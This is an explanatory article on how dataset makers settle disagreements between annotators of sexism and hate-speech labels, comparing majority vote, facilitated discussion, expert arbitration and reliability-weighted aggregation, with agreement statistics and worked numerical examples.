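# Resolving disagreement among annotators of social-bias labels: majority vote, facilitated discussion and expert arbitration

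## What is a social-bias label, and why do annotators disagree about it?

A social-bias label is a category that a person assigns to a text, image or other item to record whether and how it expresses prejudice or a stereotype about a social group. The simplest labels are "sexist" and "not sexist". AI developers need many such labels. A program that filters sexist comments, for example, learns from comments that people have labelled, and its developers use more labelled comments to measure its accuracy.

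Several people, called annotators, usually label each item, and they often disagree about bias. Most training and testing methods take one label per item, so the dataset's makers have to turn the conflicting labels into a final one, which papers often call the gold label. They can take a majority vote, hold a facilitated discussion in which the annotators talk the item through with a facilitator's guidance, or use expert arbitration (often "adjudication" in papers), in which someone who knows the subject decides. They can also leave the disagreement unresolved and store all the labels. Which of these makes sense depends a good deal on why the annotators disagreed.

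### From comments to final labels

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, built a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They picked 68 videos on subjects that tend to start arguments about gender, such as divorce, women's work and inheritance, and collected all 77,603 comments on them. Because only a small share of YouTube comments are sexist, they first used a language model to flag likely candidates, then sampled more heavily from those. The annotators never saw the model's predictions.

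The annotators worked from a codebook of written definitions, rules and examples. The codebook defined a comment as sexist if it belittled or discriminated against women, strengthened a stereotype about them or made excuses for harming them. It described eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, such as criticism of a particular woman for reasons unrelated to her gender. Three native speakers of the dialect then labelled each comment "sexist" or "not sexist", and the majority label became the final one.

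Bazaid and Zubiaga also kept the individual votes, which show disagreement that isn't visible in the final labels. All three annotators agreed on 65.9% of the comments. Of the comments with the final label "sexist", more than four in ten received it by a vote of two to one.

Many datasets use labels more detailed than yes or no. In *Annotating Online Misogyny*, Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski labelled Danish social media posts in four layers, where the answer in one layer determined whether the annotator went on to the next.

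| Layer | Question | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the post abusive? | abusive; not abusive |
| 2 | Whom does it target? | an individual; a group; another target, such as an organisation; nobody in particular |
| 3 | If a group, what kind of abuse is it? | misogyny; racism; other |
| 4 | If misogyny, which type? | sexual harassment and threats; discredit; stereotype and objectification; dominance; benevolent sexism; neosexism |

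Benevolent sexism is a stereotype phrased as a compliment. Neosexism is the denial that women still face discrimination, or resentment of those who complain about it.

Finer labels give annotators more to disagree about. In *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026), six annotators labelled each of 3,984 memes. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.28 for whether a meme was sexist. It fell to about 0.19 for the author's intention and to 0.10 for the most disputed type of sexism. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. On 362 comments, most annotators agreed that the text was about gender, but no two of them agreed on whether it treated gender negatively, positively or neutrally. One such comment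 was "Man must hustle", which some people read as a description and others as a stereotype. The Danish project was an exception, as most of its disagreements arose in the first layer, over whether a post was abusive at all.

### One post, three votes

One of the Danish posts reads, in English, "Haha! Companies in Denmark: We will never hire a woman again ..." Zeinert and colleagues list it among the types of post that were hardest to label, because the label depends on what the author meant. The author may be laughing at women, who have supposedly become too much trouble to employ, or equally at employers who would think that way.

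Suppose three annotators are asked whether the post is misogynistic, and A and B say yes, but C says no because C thinks the companies are the target of the joke.

A majority vote would make "misogynistic" the final label, which would not record C's answer. In a facilitated discussion, A, B and C would explain their readings to one another, and each could then keep or change their label. In expert arbitration, an expert would read the post and decide, and could side with C against the other two. If the disagreement were left unresolved, the dataset could carry a soft label, which records the vote as two-thirds misogynistic and one-third not. C's answer is called a minority label because fewer annotators chose it, not because of C's social group.

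### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreements are careless mistakes. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) cites the tweet "In a singular voice, art across the world", which an annotator had marked as offensive. Such mistakes seem to be rare where researchers check the work. Sandri and colleagues examined 2,574 tweets that had divided a panel of five and attributed only 12 of the splits to carelessness. (Their task was offensive language, which overlaps with bias but isn't the same.) The Arabic annotators got 98.3% of the hidden test comments right on average. If they had been that accurate throughout, independent mistakes would have split a panel of three on about 5% of comments, far below 34%. However, the test comments were clear cases, and people waver more on unclear ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on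 disagreement, cites a finding that annotators across four language tasks gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. Some of that inconsistency is probably due to indecision rather than carelessness.

Missing context is a different problem because it forces even careful annotators to guess. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a slur that the targeted group has reclaimed. Whether the text is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which annotators often cannot tell. Koch and colleagues, for example, showed their annotators only the comment, without the video's title or the surrounding thread. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which annotators judged possible hate speech differently once they had information about the author's probable race or dialect. Two annotators with the same view of racism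 can therefore label a post differently because they imagined different authors.

Irony can be hard to label even when annotators have the whole text, as with the joke about Danish companies. Quotation is also ambiguous, because a person who reposts a sexist remark without comment may be endorsing it or exposing it. Zeinert and colleagues set a rule for each case. A bare quotation without profanity counts as not abusive, since the motive for posting it is unclear, but an ambiguous ironic post counts as abusive if its topic meets one of the codebook's other criteria for abuse. These rules may help annotators agree, but they can't establish what the author meant.

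Gaps in the codebook can also cause disagreement. In the Danish scheme, whether an insult to "the media" goes on to the third layer depends on whether the media are a group of people or a kind of company, and the team had to add an entry saying they are a company. The same codebook treats support for "problematic" hashtags as a sign of abuse. It explains several hashtags, but annotators have to decide for themselves whether any others count as "problematic".

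Definitions can also overlap even when each one is clear. Under the Danish codebook, telling someone that they whine like a little girl is "dominance", although it plainly draws on a stereotype as well. The codebook uses the insult "hysterical bitches" to illustrate "stereotype and objectification", but the same insult also appears in an example of "discredit". Annotators had to choose a single type, so two people who understood a post in the same way could still give it different labels.

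Annotators also differ in what they know. The Danish word for "seat belt", used as a hashtag, refers to the disadvantages that women suffer because men have dominated research and product development. An annotator who has never met the hashtag sees a word about cars and will miss the point of a post mocking it. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, studied such gaps with 30 artificial posts about immigration, religion and gender. They wrote each post to look like ordinary opinion, but so that someone with direct experience of the targeted group would plausibly read it differently. Of 104 annotators, 60 first had a short guided conversation with a language model about their own experience. These 60 rated the posts as more harmful than the other 44 did (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and agreed with one another less.

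Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the conversation may simply have led annotators to think the researchers were looking for harm. They take the fall in agreement as evidence against this, which seems reasonable, though the posts were deliberately extreme and the effect is likely to be smaller on ordinary material. If they are right, annotators' knowledge affects their labels only when they think to use it. Fleisig and colleagues make a related distinction between two meanings of "bias", statistical deviation and prejudice. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but may also be the only one on the panel who knows the context, in which case any prejudice is in the average.

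Finally, people can understand a post and still disagree about where bias begins. One Saudi comment in the Arabic dataset held that a wife's duty is "obedience and raising the children". Two annotators labelled it sexist and one did not, although it contains no coded language or irony. Annotators also labelled comments sexist at different rates across the dataset. In the Moroccan panel, one person did so for 33.2% of the comments and another for 55.3% of the same comments. All the annotators had done well on the clear test items, so Bazaid and Zubiaga cautiously suggest that they had different thresholds for sexism.

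Sandri and colleagues attributed about 66% of their disputed tweets to the annotators' own beliefs and sensitivities, 20% to ambiguity (including sarcasm and reported speech) and 14% to missing information. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) applied the same scheme to 692 posts whose labels differed between countries and attributed more of them to ambiguity (44.3%) than to subjectivity (37.5%), so the mix evidently varies with the material. The figures for the tweets are rough. A linguist assigned the causes by reading the tweets, without asking the annotators, and inferred personal bias largely from how divisive the topic was. About 40% of the tweets also had more than one cause.

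In the running example, A could have voted that way for either of two reasons, and we can't tell which from the vote alone. A may have missed the irony, or may have seen that the joke was on the companies and still thought it sexist to make light of women losing work.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Whether a disagreement is a fault depends on what the annotators were asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two aims in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one shared rule from the codebook, whatever they think of it. A company that wants to enforce its content policy needs labels like these. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey.

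They tested the difference using 200 tweets and three groups of 20 annotators. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
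|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group had a definition to apply, but its members agreed no better than the people who were giving their opinions. Only the group with detailed guidelines agreed closely. That group was also asked to judge objectively, and the control group was not, so the guidelines may not account for all of the agreement. The tweets were hard cases, since Röttger and colleagues used only posts that had split an earlier panel two to one. High agreement shows that people could follow the guidelines, not that the guidelines set the right boundary.

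In a prescriptive project with the Danish rule on irony, an ambiguous joke on a topic like this counts as abuse, so C's "no" is an error. Somebody should correct it, unless C can show that the post is not ambiguous, in which case the codebook needs a better entry on satire. The disagreement is useful mainly as a sign that the label or the codebook needs fixing. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of posts on gender-based abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, used this approach. The project team met the annotators after each of the first two batches to discuss disagreements, found weaknesses in the guidelines, revised them and had the earlier posts relabelled.

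In a descriptive project, C had to answer a different question: "Do you find this misogynistic?" C does not, and truthfully said so. The answer breaks no rule, and overwriting it with the majority's view would falsify the survey. Descriptive projects also naturally suit perspectivism, the view that several labels for one item can be valid and should stay in the data. Annotators still make slips, but these are harder to catch because an odd answer may be sincere. Munir and colleagues say the fall in agreement they found would be a failure in a prescriptive project but is exactly what researchers want in a perspectivist one.

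In practice, the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation is often unclear. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets on hate speech and other abuse and could not clearly classify two of them. One of the two gave annotators 11 specific criteria, but some were worded so loosely that they left room for personal opinion. Koch and colleagues describe their annotation as "primarily prescriptive" but keep the individual labels because they expect people's beliefs to affect how they apply a rule about gender. That seems sensible, since no codebook covers every post and annotators use their own judgement for the rest.

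Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) raise a more basic objection to asking for opinions about bias. In *Subjective Isms?*, they argue that it treats every position on sexism or racism as equally valid. In their view, offence is personal, whereas stereotypes belong to a culture and exist whether or not a given reader minds them. The claim that women need protecting, for example, is a stereotype even if a reader sees nothing wrong with it. They propose that annotators say whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group, and record offence separately. That would remove disagreements in which one annotator reports offence and another identifies a stereotype. It would not settle the disagreement over the Danish joke, which refers to a prejudice against hiring women on either reading but leaves open whether the author shares it.

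## How can one tell whether a resolved label is better?

A vote could label the Danish joke about never hiring a woman again "misogynistic", while an expert could label it "not misogynistic". Choosing between those labels requires some idea of what makes a label good, and "label quality" can mean at least five different things.

| Meaning | Question |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Do annotators who work separately give the same labels? |
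| Stability | Does the same annotator give the same label again later? |
| Accuracy | Do the labels match a trusted reference answer? |
| Validity | Do the labels capture what the project set out to measure, such as sexism? |
| Usefulness | Can developers train or test a model with the labels? |

Most projects report only agreement. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Several interviewees knew that annotators can agree and still be wrong, but they aimed for high agreement anyway, often because they thought others would not accept their labels without it.

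### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators, D and E, label the same 100 posts as biased or not biased.

| | E: biased | E: not biased |
|---|---|---|
| **D: biased** | 6 | 4 |
| **D: not biased** | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92 posts, so their raw agreement is 0.92. However, most of the posts are harmless, and two people who mostly answer "not biased" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

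kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

D and E each called 10 posts biased. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both have said "biased" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the posts and "not biased" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56, which means D and E achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

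Kappa is low here because biased posts are rare. If half the posts had been biased and D and E had still disagreed on eight, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.84. Artstein and Poesio defend this property of kappa in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. When nearly every post is harmless, people can agree on almost everything without reading carefully, so reliability depends on whether they pick out the same rare cases. D and E did so only moderately well, since E confirmed six of the ten posts that D called biased. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a study of posts from Myanmar, describes an extreme case in which one annotator finds the only hateful post in a batch of 100 and the other finds none. They agree on 99% of the posts, but their kappa is 0.

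Cohen's kappa works for only two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. On the Danish joke, A and B agree but neither agrees with C, so one pair in three agrees and the post scores 0.33. The observed agreement is the average of these scores over all the posts, and the chance agreement is calculated from the panel's pooled labels.

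Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle missing labels and count small differences between labels as less serious than large ones. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when small differences counted for less and 0.48 when all differences counted equally. The choice of weighting matters for bias labels that record severity.

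It is hard to say what score is good enough. Many researchers treat 0.8 as reliable and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, but Artstein and Poesio call such judgements "little more than a black art". *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, also warns against fixed thresholds and against comparing scores from different formulas. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to rare categories, and it gives D and E 0.90 for the same labels. Small samples also make scores less certain. With 100 posts, a rough 95% confidence interval for D and E's kappa runs from 0.26 to 0.85.

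### Agreement reached by talking

Suppose D and E discuss their eight disputed posts until they agree on each one. Kappa rises to 1, as it would have even if they had tossed a coin for each post. The discussion may well have improved some of the labels, but kappa cannot show whether it did. If D and E looked only at the disputed posts, any mistakes they shared on the other 92 remain.

This is why methodologists insist on measuring agreement before annotators talk. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff argues that measuring agreement should show whether other people could produce the same data from the same written instructions. Later users of a dataset have the codebook, but they didn't hear D and E's discussion. Annotators must therefore work without communicating about the task. If they discuss how to read the instructions or settle their doubts by consensus, Krippendorff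 says, they get "deceptively higher" agreement, which no longer indicates whether others could repeat the work. Artstein and Poesio apply the same objection to annotators who discuss their judgements and then vote. They also warn that experts who have worked together for years may agree because they know the purpose of the research, whatever the instructions say.

People can also reach agreement for reasons unrelated to the text. Halpin (2025) gives two examples from health research in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*. In one project, a medical illustrator often deferred to a more experienced researcher. In another, team members gave way on one passage in return for support on a different one. These are one researcher's recollections, so they can't show how common the problem is, but the final agreement figure would look the same whether people agreed because of the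 text or for other reasons.

Annotators can still discuss their disagreements. A team can calculate kappa from the original labels, hold the discussion, improve the codebook and then have the annotators label new posts separately. If agreement is higher on the new posts, the annotators have learned to apply the categories more consistently.

Annotators may rely on a shared understanding that is not in the codebook, and adding a newcomer can reveal this. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones for the third round of labelling, and exact agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The experienced pair may have developed unwritten rules, or the newcomer may have needed more training. Either way, the written instructions were not enough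 to make the newcomer label as the other two did.

### Stable labels and valid labels

Asking the same annotators again tests whether their answers are stable. Suppose A and C relabel the Danish joke some months later. If both repeat their answers, they probably have a settled difference of opinion. If A switches to "not misogynistic", the original two-to-one majority depended partly on when A voted.

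Researchers rarely check whether annotators give a post the same label when they see it again. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-technology research reported such a test. Researchers have not agreed on how long to wait before the second labelling, and annotators who see a post again too soon may remember their first answer.

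People can be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, no rating moved by more than one point, yet alpha between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Even an expert can be inconsistent over time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled them, then repeated the task months later. The boundaries were much the same, but the labels differed. Neither task involved bias, but it would make sense for a project with a layered scheme like the Danish one to test annotators' consistency on each layer separately, since an annotator could be consistent on whether a post is abusive but not on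 the type of misogyny.

For a descriptive project, the stability of each annotator's labels is arguably a better test than agreement between annotators. Annotators can reasonably hold different views, but opinions that change at random are of little use as survey data.

Even stable, unanimous labels can be wrong. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may agree because they share a prejudice, which is especially problematic when the task is to recognise prejudice. If every annotator regards "women need protecting" as a compliment, they will all label it "not sexist", and will do so again if asked a year later.

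Validity concerns whether the labels measure the right thing, and Harvey and colleagues describe several ways to examine it. One is to check that the codebook covers the whole concept. If a codebook defined sexism as insults to women, annotators could apply it perfectly and still miss all benevolent sexism. Another is to check whether the labels measure something they shouldn't. For example, if "sexist" labels mostly track swear words, the dataset may be recording rudeness.

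Artstein and Poesio treat agreement as a precondition for validity, because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories don't suit the material. That reasoning works for a prescriptive project but not for a descriptive one, where one annotator's "yes" and another's "no" can both be accurate.

### Marking one's own homework

Testing whether a resolved label is accurate requires a reference answer. Krippendorff notes that trusted standards are rare and that nobody would need annotators if one existed for every item. Many teams use their own final labels as the standard, which makes the test circular.

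Scoring two procedures against labels that one of them produced measures only how often the two differ. If a team treats the labels from discussion as correct, discussion scores 100%, and majority vote is marked wrong wherever the group overturned it. If the team treated the majority labels as correct instead, majority vote would win by the same margin.

Scores for individual annotators have a milder version of the problem. If three people label posts "biased" or "not biased" by tossing coins, each will match the majority on 75% of posts on average, because their own vote counts toward the majority.

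A classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples, can score well on accuracy even if those labels are wrong. Teams usually measure accuracy against more labels from the same procedure, so a classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes scores higher for repeating them. Two of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed nevertheless thought that labels could count as valid if they produced an accurate classifier.

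Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated this with a simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate human error. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and once against the correct ones.

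When the simulated annotators made random errors, the network's true accuracy was higher than its test score. It couldn't learn errors that had no pattern, so it was sometimes right where the test label was wrong. When the annotators overused one label, however, the network learned to overuse it too. At low values of kappa, this made its score against the corrupted labels higher than its true accuracy. The same could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 when the items' features were weakly linked to their labels.

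The simulation used abstract categories, but one-sided disagreement also occurs in bias labelling. In the Moroccan panel, for example, one annotator called far more comments sexist than another did. Kappa is almost the same whether disagreement is one-sided or balanced. D and E each called four posts biased that the other did not. If D had instead called all eight biased and E none of them, kappa would still have been about 0.56. Reidsma and Carletta therefore advise teams to look for patterns in the disagreements.

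Their results also show that labels can be useful without being correct. A developer can train a good model on labels with many random errors, and a model can score very well on labels that are consistently wrong.

### Tests that could show an improvement

An informative test compares the resolved labels with something the procedure didn't produce. One option is a panel of people who took no part in the original labelling or in resolving the disagreements. They label a random sample of posts without seeing anyone else's answers, and the team scores each procedure against the panel's labels. Disputed posts are enough to compare two procedures, but the sample must also include undisputed posts to reveal mistakes that all the original annotators shared.

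A prescriptive project needs a panel of people who know the codebook well, often experts, although experts disagree too. A descriptive project needs a panel drawn from the population whose opinions it records. Either panel's answers are a better reference than the team's own labels, but they are still fallible because the panel may share the annotators' blind spots.

A team can also have a second group repeat the whole procedure separately on the same posts, then compute kappa between the two groups' final labels to measure how repeatable the results are. This avoids the problem with D and E, whose kappa of 1 came from comparing two people who had just agreed with each other. If a group's senior member tends to decide the outcome, groups with different senior members should produce different labels.

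The second group must not see the first group's labels. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, reports that annotators who check a model's suggested labels tend to accept plausible ones. Seeing an existing human label would probably have a similar effect.

A team can also test its codebook on statements from established psychological scales of sexism or prejudice. Psychologists wrote many of these statements to express a particular attitude, so if annotators label one that was written to be sexist as "not sexist", there is a problem with either the codebook or their reading of it. A validity checklist from GESIS, a German social science institute, describes researchers who based their codebook on four dimensions of sexism from the psychological literature and had five crowdworkers try it on the scale statements. The checklist reports 86% agreement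 for the majority verdict (at least three of the five votes).

This connects the labels to earlier research independently of the annotators' opinions. But survey statements are usually short and direct, whereas many disputed posts are ironic or depend on context. A codebook could therefore do well on every scale and still leave A, B and C divided over the Danish joke.

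## How does majority vote work, and when does it fail?

Under majority vote, an item's final label is the one that more than half of its annotators chose, so A and B outvote C on the Danish joke. The team doesn't have to arrange a meeting or find an expert, and anyone with the individual votes can check the count.

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and other online abuse and found that voting was the most common way of settling disagreements. Dataset creators used a simple majority rule for 48 datasets, brought in additional annotators for 27, discarded disputed items for nine, held meetings for eight and did something else for 12. Some used more than one method, so these counts overlap. For 31 datasets, the creators did not report how they handled disagreements.

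### Ties, thresholds and discarded items

With two labels and an odd number of annotators, one label always has a majority. Ties can occur when the number of annotators is even, when there are more than two labels, or when annotators may choose several labels. Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, faced many ties in a collection of 11,021 Turkish tweets about refugees, ethnic minorities and other subjects. Three annotators assigned each tweet to one or more of six categories, ranging from "no hate speech" through discrimination and insults to threats.

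A team can break a tie at random or drop the item. Dehghan and colleagues also treated their categories as a rough scale of severity, so they could take the mildest of the tied labels, the most severe or the average. Another of their rules gives each annotator one vote, split equally among the labels they choose. Suppose one annotator chooses "discrimination" and "generalisation", a second chooses only "generalisation", and a third chooses "discrimination" and "insult". Discrimination and generalisation tie with two mentions each, but generalisation wins by 1.5 votes to 1 when votes are split.

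Teams can also change how many votes a label needs, or who casts them.

| Rule | How it works | Result for the Danish joke |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half the votes decide | Misogynistic |
| Supermajority | A label needs a larger share, such as three-quarters | No final label yet |
| One vote is enough | Any "yes" makes the item misogynistic | Misogynistic |
| Discarding | Only unanimous items stay in the dataset | Dropped |
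| Extra annotator | Two people label the item, and a third votes only if they disagree | Misogynistic |

The last rule saves work, but it can hide disagreement. If A and B happen to label the joke first, they agree and C never sees it.

### The case for voting

The strongest argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

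Suppose A, B and C each label 80% of posts correctly. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, since any of the three could be wrong. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

| Accuracy of each annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
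| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Three fairly good annotators together can thus be as accurate as one very good one. The extra-annotator rule achieves the same 89.6% with fewer labels, because two annotators who are each right 80% of the time disagree on 32% of posts, and the third has to label only those.

Discarding disputed posts makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it removes nearly half the data, including most of the difficult posts. All three annotators agree on 52% of posts, and 98.5% of those unanimous labels are correct. In the Arabic dataset of YouTube comments, this rule would have removed more than four in ten of the comments that the majority considered sexist.

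More complicated ways of combining votes don't always improve on a simple majority. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) sets out conditions under which a simple majority recovers the correct labels as well as the best possible rule could. The easiest case is a panel whose members are equally accurate on two equally common labels, since there is no reason to give any member more weight.

All of this assumes that the item has a correct label regardless of how people vote. That assumption is reasonable in a prescriptive project but not in a descriptive one. Wang and colleagues point out that a single label removes the diversity that a descriptive project is meant to record.

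### Shared blind spots

If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is less accurate than a single annotator, and a vote of five is less accurate still (bottom row of the table). Annotators who do well overall can be this inaccurate on particular kinds of post.

Suppose a post contains a coded slur that only a fifth of the annotator pool recognises. Most members of a randomly chosen three-person panel will recognise it 10.4% of the time. For a five-person panel, the figure falls to 5.8%, so adding annotators from the same pool makes the final label less likely to be correct. At least one member of a three-person panel recognises the slur 48.8% of the time, but in almost four out of five of those cases, only one member does and the other two outvote them.

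If one "biased" vote were enough, the panel would catch the slur whenever anyone recognised it, but it would also mislabel more harmless posts. Suppose each annotator wrongly labels 10% of harmless posts as biased. Three annotators who err independently would produce a wrong majority on 2.8% of harmless posts, but at least one wrong vote on 27.1%. In a collection of 1,000 posts of which 50 are biased, the one-vote rule would mislabel about 257 harmless posts, compared with 27 under majority vote. It therefore makes more sense to treat a lone "biased" vote as a reason to review the post than as a final label.

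Some lone votes are worth reviewing. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that flags posts on which the targeted group would probably disagree with the majority.

The other assumption, independence, fails more often than one might expect. Annotators who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they read the same codebook, lack the same context or grew up with the same stereotypes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and notes that they usually make people right or wrong together.

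For example, suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on ordinary posts but only 40% of the time on ironic ones, which make up a fifth of the collection. Their average accuracy is still 80%. But a majority of three is right on 84.8% of posts, instead of the 89.6% expected if annotators were 80% accurate on every post. A majority of five is right on 85.7% instead of 94.2%. A huge panel would get every ordinary post right and every ironic one wrong, so its accuracy would be 80%, the same as a single annotator's.

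Majority vote can also amplify a shared prejudice. Suppose annotators wrongly call 20% of harmless comments toxic, but 40% of harmless comments that mention a minority group, a gap of 20 percentage points. After a vote among three annotators, the error rates fall to 10.4% and 35.2%, but the gap widens to almost 25 points. The gap narrows again only in larger panels.

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, analysed this effect mathematically. In one of their simulations, in which most annotators were competent, majority vote amplified the bias in panels of fewer than about 15 people. In larger panels, the gap approached the gap in the true labels. Few bias datasets have panels that large, and a larger panel helps only if enough of its members judge the affected comments correctly.

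### When votes split over fine categories

Majority vote can also miss agreement among annotators. Suppose A, B and C use the four-layer Danish scheme to label a post that mocks women drivers. All three consider it misogynistic, but A chooses "dominance", B "stereotype and objectification" and C "discredit". If the team counts only these final categories, the vote is a three-way tie, and if it also discards ties, it loses a post that all three considered misogynistic.

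The result is worse if two more annotators, D and E, join the panel and both answer "not abusive". That label then has two votes and each type of misogyny has one, so "not abusive" wins, although three of the five annotators found the post misogynistic.

Voting level by level avoids this:

| Question | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the post abusive? | 3 yes, 2 no | Abusive |
| Whom does it target? | 3 for a group | A group |
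| What kind of abuse is it? | 3 for misogyny | Misogyny |
| Which type of misogyny? | 1, 1 and 1 | Undecided |

The team can record the post as misogynistic and then break the tie over its type, or leave the type blank. One weakness is that fewer people vote at each successive level. D and E don't vote on the type because they stopped at the first question. If A and B alone had called the post abusive, any disagreement between them at a later level would have been a tie.

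Dehghan and colleagues did something similar by merging their six categories into four, and then into "hate speech" and "no hate speech", before they counted votes. The rate of disagreement fell only from about 13% to 12% and then 10%. The drop may have been small partly because their formula let one annotator cast several votes for the same merged category. An annotator who chose both "insult" and "threat" cast two votes for "hate speech", enough to tie with two annotators who saw no hate speech. Letting each person cast one vote per level would prevent this.

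Neighbouring categories can account for much of the disagreement in a dataset. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that 42.6% of the disagreement in HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal", was between "hate speech" and "offensive". This suggests that annotators drew the line between the two in different places. Voting first on whether a post is either of these would settle that part of the disagreement. It wouldn't help a company that removes hate speech but allows offensive posts, because the company needs to tell the two apart.

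### Weighting annotators by reliability

A simple majority gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate how reliable each person is without knowing any of the correct answers. They designed it for errors in patient records, but it has become a standard method for combining annotators' labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips with labels for boredom, confusion and similar states, describes the procedure in four steps:

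1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from the annotators' votes. A majority vote is a common starting point.
2. Treat these estimates as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

Each annotator's error rates form a table called a confusion matrix. For each possible true label, it gives the probability that the annotator chooses each label (*CrowdAgent*, 2025). The method can therefore weight someone's "biased" votes differently from their "not biased" votes. If an annotator calls far too many comments sexist, for example, the method gives their "sexist" votes little weight and their "not sexist" votes a lot.

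Suppose the method has reached the following estimates for A, B and C, and that biased and harmless posts are equally common.

| | Says "biased" when the post is biased | Says "biased" when it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% |

On the Danish joke, A and B say "biased" and C says "not biased". The odds that the post is biased start at 1 to 1. A's and B's votes each multiply them by 60/40, or 1.5, which brings them to 2.25 to 1. C's vote multiplies them by 10/90, or one-ninth, because C rarely misses a biased post. The final odds are 0.25 to 1, a 20% chance that the joke is biased, so the calculation favors C's label over the majority's.

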